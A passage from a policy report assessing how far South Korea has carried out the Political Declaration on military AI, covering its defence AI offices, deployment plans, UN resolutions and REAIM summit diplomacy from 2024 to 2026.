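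Supporters defended the Blueprint as a first step. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research called it "an incremental step forward" and warned that moving too fast could drive many countries away (Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*). Cho also described it as only a beginning and promised to work on implementation measures. Brekelmans wrote more bluntly on social media that there were "no principles and agreements yet" and that states needed them to confront countries that break the rules (DW, *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, 2024).

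Persi Paoli's defence of modest rules is reasonable, but it does not answer Harjani's complaint about resources. Money for training or legal expertise would more likely attract hesitant governments than deter them.

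## Has South Korea done what the Declaration asks?

South Korea has largely kept its diplomatic commitments under the Declaration, but there is little public evidence that its armed forces follow the ten measures. The government has created offices for defence AI and plans to spend heavily on it. In its fullest public statement on the subject, it does not report any legal reviews, testing rules or training courses in force. Some may exist but be unpublished, since the Declaration lets each government decide what information is appropriate to release.

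| Undertaking | Public evidence | What is missing | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implement the measures | New offices and senior posts; draft safety standards for AI weapons | Signs of legal reviews, testing rules or training in force | Weak |
| Make the commitment public and release information | A place on the American list; a 2025 submission to the UN | An account of how South Korea applies each measure | Strong on the commitment, weak on the information |
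| Support other efforts | REAIM summits and three UN resolutions | Support for binding rules, which the Declaration does not require | Strong |
| Keep talking with the other endorsing states | A briefing at the 2024 plenary | An attempt to revive the meetings | Fair for 2024, none since |
| Promote and refine the measures | Endorsement of later texts on the same subjects | A proposal to change or add to the measures | Weak |
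| Engage other countries | UN debates, talks and resolutions | Efforts to promote the Declaration itself | Strong on military AI, weak on the Declaration |

### Offices and rules at home

The fullest statement of what South Korea has done is the paper it submitted to the UN Secretary-General in 2025 on military AI other than lethal autonomous weapons. According to the paper, the defence ministry created a Data Policy Division in 2022, launched a Defense Data and AI Committee in 2024 as its highest decision-making body in this area, and added a Defense AI Policy team in 2025.

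The division is older than the Declaration, so the endorsement cannot explain it. The committee matches the Declaration more closely, because measure C calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence systems. But the submission does not specify which systems the committee examines or whether it can stop one, and a committee of senior officials may equally exist to speed projects up.

Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, reports that the ministry reorganised again in January 2026, creating a deputy minister's post to direct the use of AI in combat, logistics and information systems, and a bureau for AI policy and data. The government also planned to appoint a Chief AI Officer for Defense. It reasoned that it could not mobilise money, data or accountability effectively without one organisation in charge. Faster adoption was certainly one aim and may be the main one,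 but clearer responsibility would also help with measure C.

None of this shows that the military tests its AI systems or trains their users as the Declaration asks. Showing that would require more specific evidence, such as a rule that a system must pass certain tests before it enters service, or a course on automation bias. The submission contains sensible principles, such as that staff should be able to understand and trace what an AI system produces, but it only supports further discussion of testing, monitoring and training, much as the Blueprint does. The one Korean project it describes is a pilot that uses AI to make a peacekeeping camp in South Sudan safer and more efficient, and it gives no details of how the system was tested.

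The submission does not mention legal reviews either, but South Korea may still conduct them. The first Additional Protocol already requires it to review new weapons, and governments rarely publish the results.

About 30 experts, some from the state arms procurement agency, have been writing safety and reliability standards for AI weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Defence AI Centre at heart of Korean strategy*. These standards are the closest thing South Korea has to testing rules, and they could cover much of measures I and J if the armed forces adopt them. They are part of a strategy that also gives defence firms access to large amounts of military data so that they can develop weapons faster.

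South Korea's main AI law, the AI Basic Act, excludes AI that serves only national defence or security (Article 4). Parliament passed the Act in December 2024, and it was due to take effect in January 2026, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. Choi describes plans for a separate Defense AI Framework Act, which legislators hoped to propose in the first quarter of 2026 and pass in the second. In her account, its main purpose was to give the new defence AI organisation a legal basis. Such a law would not necessarily include rules for testing defence AI.

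Neither Choi nor the submission mentions defence ministry guidance on responsible AI. Such guidance may exist in internal documents, so this is weak evidence that there is none. Still, it is odd that the government cited none when the UN asked for its views on this subject.

### The pace of deployment

Meanwhile, the military is adopting AI quickly. Front-line units such as the 22nd Infantry Division already use it to analyse surveillance footage, partly because a shrinking population leaves the army with fewer sentries. Work has begun on an AI-assisted version of the command system that South Korean and American forces share, with a target date of 2029. For 2026, the ministry and the procurement agency set aside 142.7 billion won (roughly $100 million) for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving, four times as much as the year before. The arms maker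 Hanwha is developing a weapon that uses AI in flight to find targets and launch suicide drones at them.

Some of this is still only planned. Choi lists the army's tactical command system among the places where AI is already in use, but she describes its recent upgrade as groundwork for later AI. Still, South Korea seems clearly headed toward greater military use of AI. Yoo (2026), in *AI's battlefield rise from Ukraine to Iran driving South Korean defense overhaul*, reports that recent wars have made Seoul feel it must move faster, and that officials think AI could become a deterrent comparable to nuclear weapons.

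The plans make testing and training more urgent. Under the "Kill Chain", South Korea's plan for striking North Korean missiles before launch, AI would identify targets and shorten the time needed to decide on a strike. An operator who trusts a false alert would have less time to discover the mistake. Choi warns that imperfect AI could cause unintended escalation, and that North Korea might use its nuclear weapons early if it believed the South's AI could find and destroy them.

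She recommends that South Korea and the United States discuss shared safeguards for their combined forces, which suggests that any existing safeguards are limited. Those talks may be harder now that the Pentagon accepts "any lawful use" of AI.

Choi's brief about stability on the Korean Peninsula does not mention the Declaration. The brief does not set out to assess compliance, so the omission does not prove that South Korea has neglected the Declaration. But Choi works at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses and has advised the defence ministry. She would probably have known if the Declaration had changed how the military buys or tests AI, and such a change would have been relevant to her recommendations.

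### Information and discussion

South Korea's commitment is public mostly because of the United States. The submission's only mention of the Declaration is in a list of initiatives, with no note that South Korea has endorsed it.

South Korea deserves some credit for releasing information. Only 31 UN member states sent their views to the Secretary-General, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, and the Korean paper is fairly detailed on principles. But the government was answering a UN request and did not go through the Declaration's measures. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold test results, but a poor reason not to tell the public whether the military requires tests at all.

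There is no sign that South Korea tried to revive the discussions among endorsing states or proposed refinements to the measures. It put its effort into REAIM and the UN instead, a reasonable choice because both cover the same subject and include many of the same governments.

### Should the rules be binding?

The submission describes the Declaration, REAIM and the UN talks as "mutually reinforcing and complementary". It opposes legally binding rules for now, arguing that they would be premature while the technology and policies are still developing and countries do not yet share an understanding of what responsible military AI is. It also argues that too much focus on risk could stifle innovation. This position is compatible with the Declaration, which is not legally binding.

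The Declaration's history is a good argument for binding rules, because its meetings stopped after an election in one country. States can leave treaties too, but usually only after formal notice, and a treaty can provide for meetings that do not depend on one government's invitations.

Pressure for binding rules has been strongest on autonomous weapons, which the submission leaves aside. In May 2025, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding instrument on these weapons. That September, 42 states declared they were ready to move towards negotiations on a new instrument, but did not specify whether it should be binding. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin list these states, and South Korea is not among them.

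The Netherlands, South Korea's closest partner on military AI, has gone further on one point. In the same month, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof urged UN members to sign a binding agreement to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025).

South Korea is right that a shared understanding is hard to reach. In 2025, after more than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons alone, diplomats were still arguing over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition and whether a weapon has to identify targets as well as select them. A treaty on all military AI would be harder still. But this difficulty is a much weaker argument against narrow rules. Governments can agree that a human must decide on nuclear use without first agreeing on what responsible AI is, and South Korea itself called such human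 control "crucial" in its submission.

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) cites a report in which anonymous sources describe the final 15 hours of the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons. They said American and Russian diplomats rewrote the draft and deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" manner. Supporters of a treaty may now want to move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a text. Russia and the United States would probably not join a treaty negotiated there, and South Korea might then have to follow rules that neither its main ally nor North Korea had accepted. Seoul is probably considering this risk, although the submission does not give it as a reason for caution.

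### The UN resolutions of 2024 and 2025

South Korea's work at the UN is the best evidence that it supports other efforts on responsible military AI. With the Netherlands, it led the first General Assembly resolution on military AI, which the First Committee adopted on 6 November 2024 and the full Assembly on 24 December. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI, stressed the need to help developing countries, and asked the Secretary-General for the report to which South Korea later contributed.

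*ROK-led Resolution on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain Adopted* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes "overwhelming support" for the resolution but gives no figures. It mentions the REAIM summits but not the Declaration. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) names the United States, South Korea and 20 other countries as sponsors of the draft. The United States also voted for the resolution.

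The second resolution, in 2025, arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva. The First Committee approved it by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. This time the United States voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, 2025). The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, again with 5 abstentions, and the same five countries opposed it (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025).

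Sources give different dates for the votes. Just Security places the American vote in October 2025, but the First Committee voted on 6 November. South Korea's deputy ambassador introduced the draft that day (Kim, 2025, *General Statement on the Draft Resolutions in Cluster 5*), and the foreign ministry gives the same date for the vote (Lee, 2025, *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee*). The confusion may come from an earlier American speech, dated 27 October, that rejects UN efforts to control AI (United States, 2025, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*). *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives 5 December for the General Assembly's vote, but the UN gives 1 December.

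The American delegation explained its vote by warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That warning seems exaggerated for a three-day meeting, but the worry about where the talks might lead had some basis, because the Secretary-General had recommended a dedicated UN process on military AI. In the October speech, the United States also claimed to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use, so it had not disowned the idea behind the Declaration.

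South Korea went ahead without its main ally and had more than 60 co-sponsors. Kim presented the Geneva talks as part of a "step-by-step process", and the ministry said its approach was gradual and took account of countries' different positions. This caution probably helped the resolution win its large majority, but it also meant that the resolution required very little of any army.

Six weeks before the vote, South Korea had used its temporary seat on the Security Council to hold an open debate on AI, chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. About 80 states and observers took part, by Kim's count. South Korea also used the occasion to launch the final report of REAIM's Global Commission, which kept the REAIM process active while its third summit was delayed.

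### The summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 endorsed its outcome document, the Pathways to Action, at the summit. The United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). RSIS counted 40 endorsers by late February. A later, undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes 45 endorsers, South Korea among them. The list does not show whether South Korea was one of the first 35.

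The Pathways to Action contains 20 non-binding principles. Several resemble the Declaration's measures, including those on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing and training. The text also encourages states to share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security". The Declaration contains a similar undertaking on information, with a similar exception.

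Far fewer states gave their support than the 61 that had backed the Blueprint. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Delegates also said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. South Korea nevertheless endorsed a text that was more specific than the Blueprint and lacked American backing. This is better evidence of its own commitment than the 2023 endorsement, which it could have given mainly to please Washington.

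The Pathways to Action did not replace the Declaration's meetings. RSIS notes that it omitted the Global Commission's proposals for a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. The summit also ended without naming a host for a fourth summit.

### Geneva and New York in 2026

The informal talks arranged by the second resolution took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States stayed away. Experts described how armed forces were using AI, including the Maven system that had helped American forces pick targets in Iran. Participants discussed options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information, according to Klare. They reached no consensus, but they largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. Russia firmly opposed anything binding.

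South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that governments spend the following months considering what the General Assembly should do next. This modest procedural proposal fit South Korea's preference for small steps. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain*, published in July 2026, said the talks might lead to a more permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance would probably make this difficult.

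The First Committee adopted a third resolution led by South Korea and the Netherlands on 30 October 2026. It provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website. The foreign ministry counted 171 votes in favour, five more than in the Committee a year earlier. At most 22 of the UN's 193 members therefore withheld their support, but the total does not show whether the United States was one of them.
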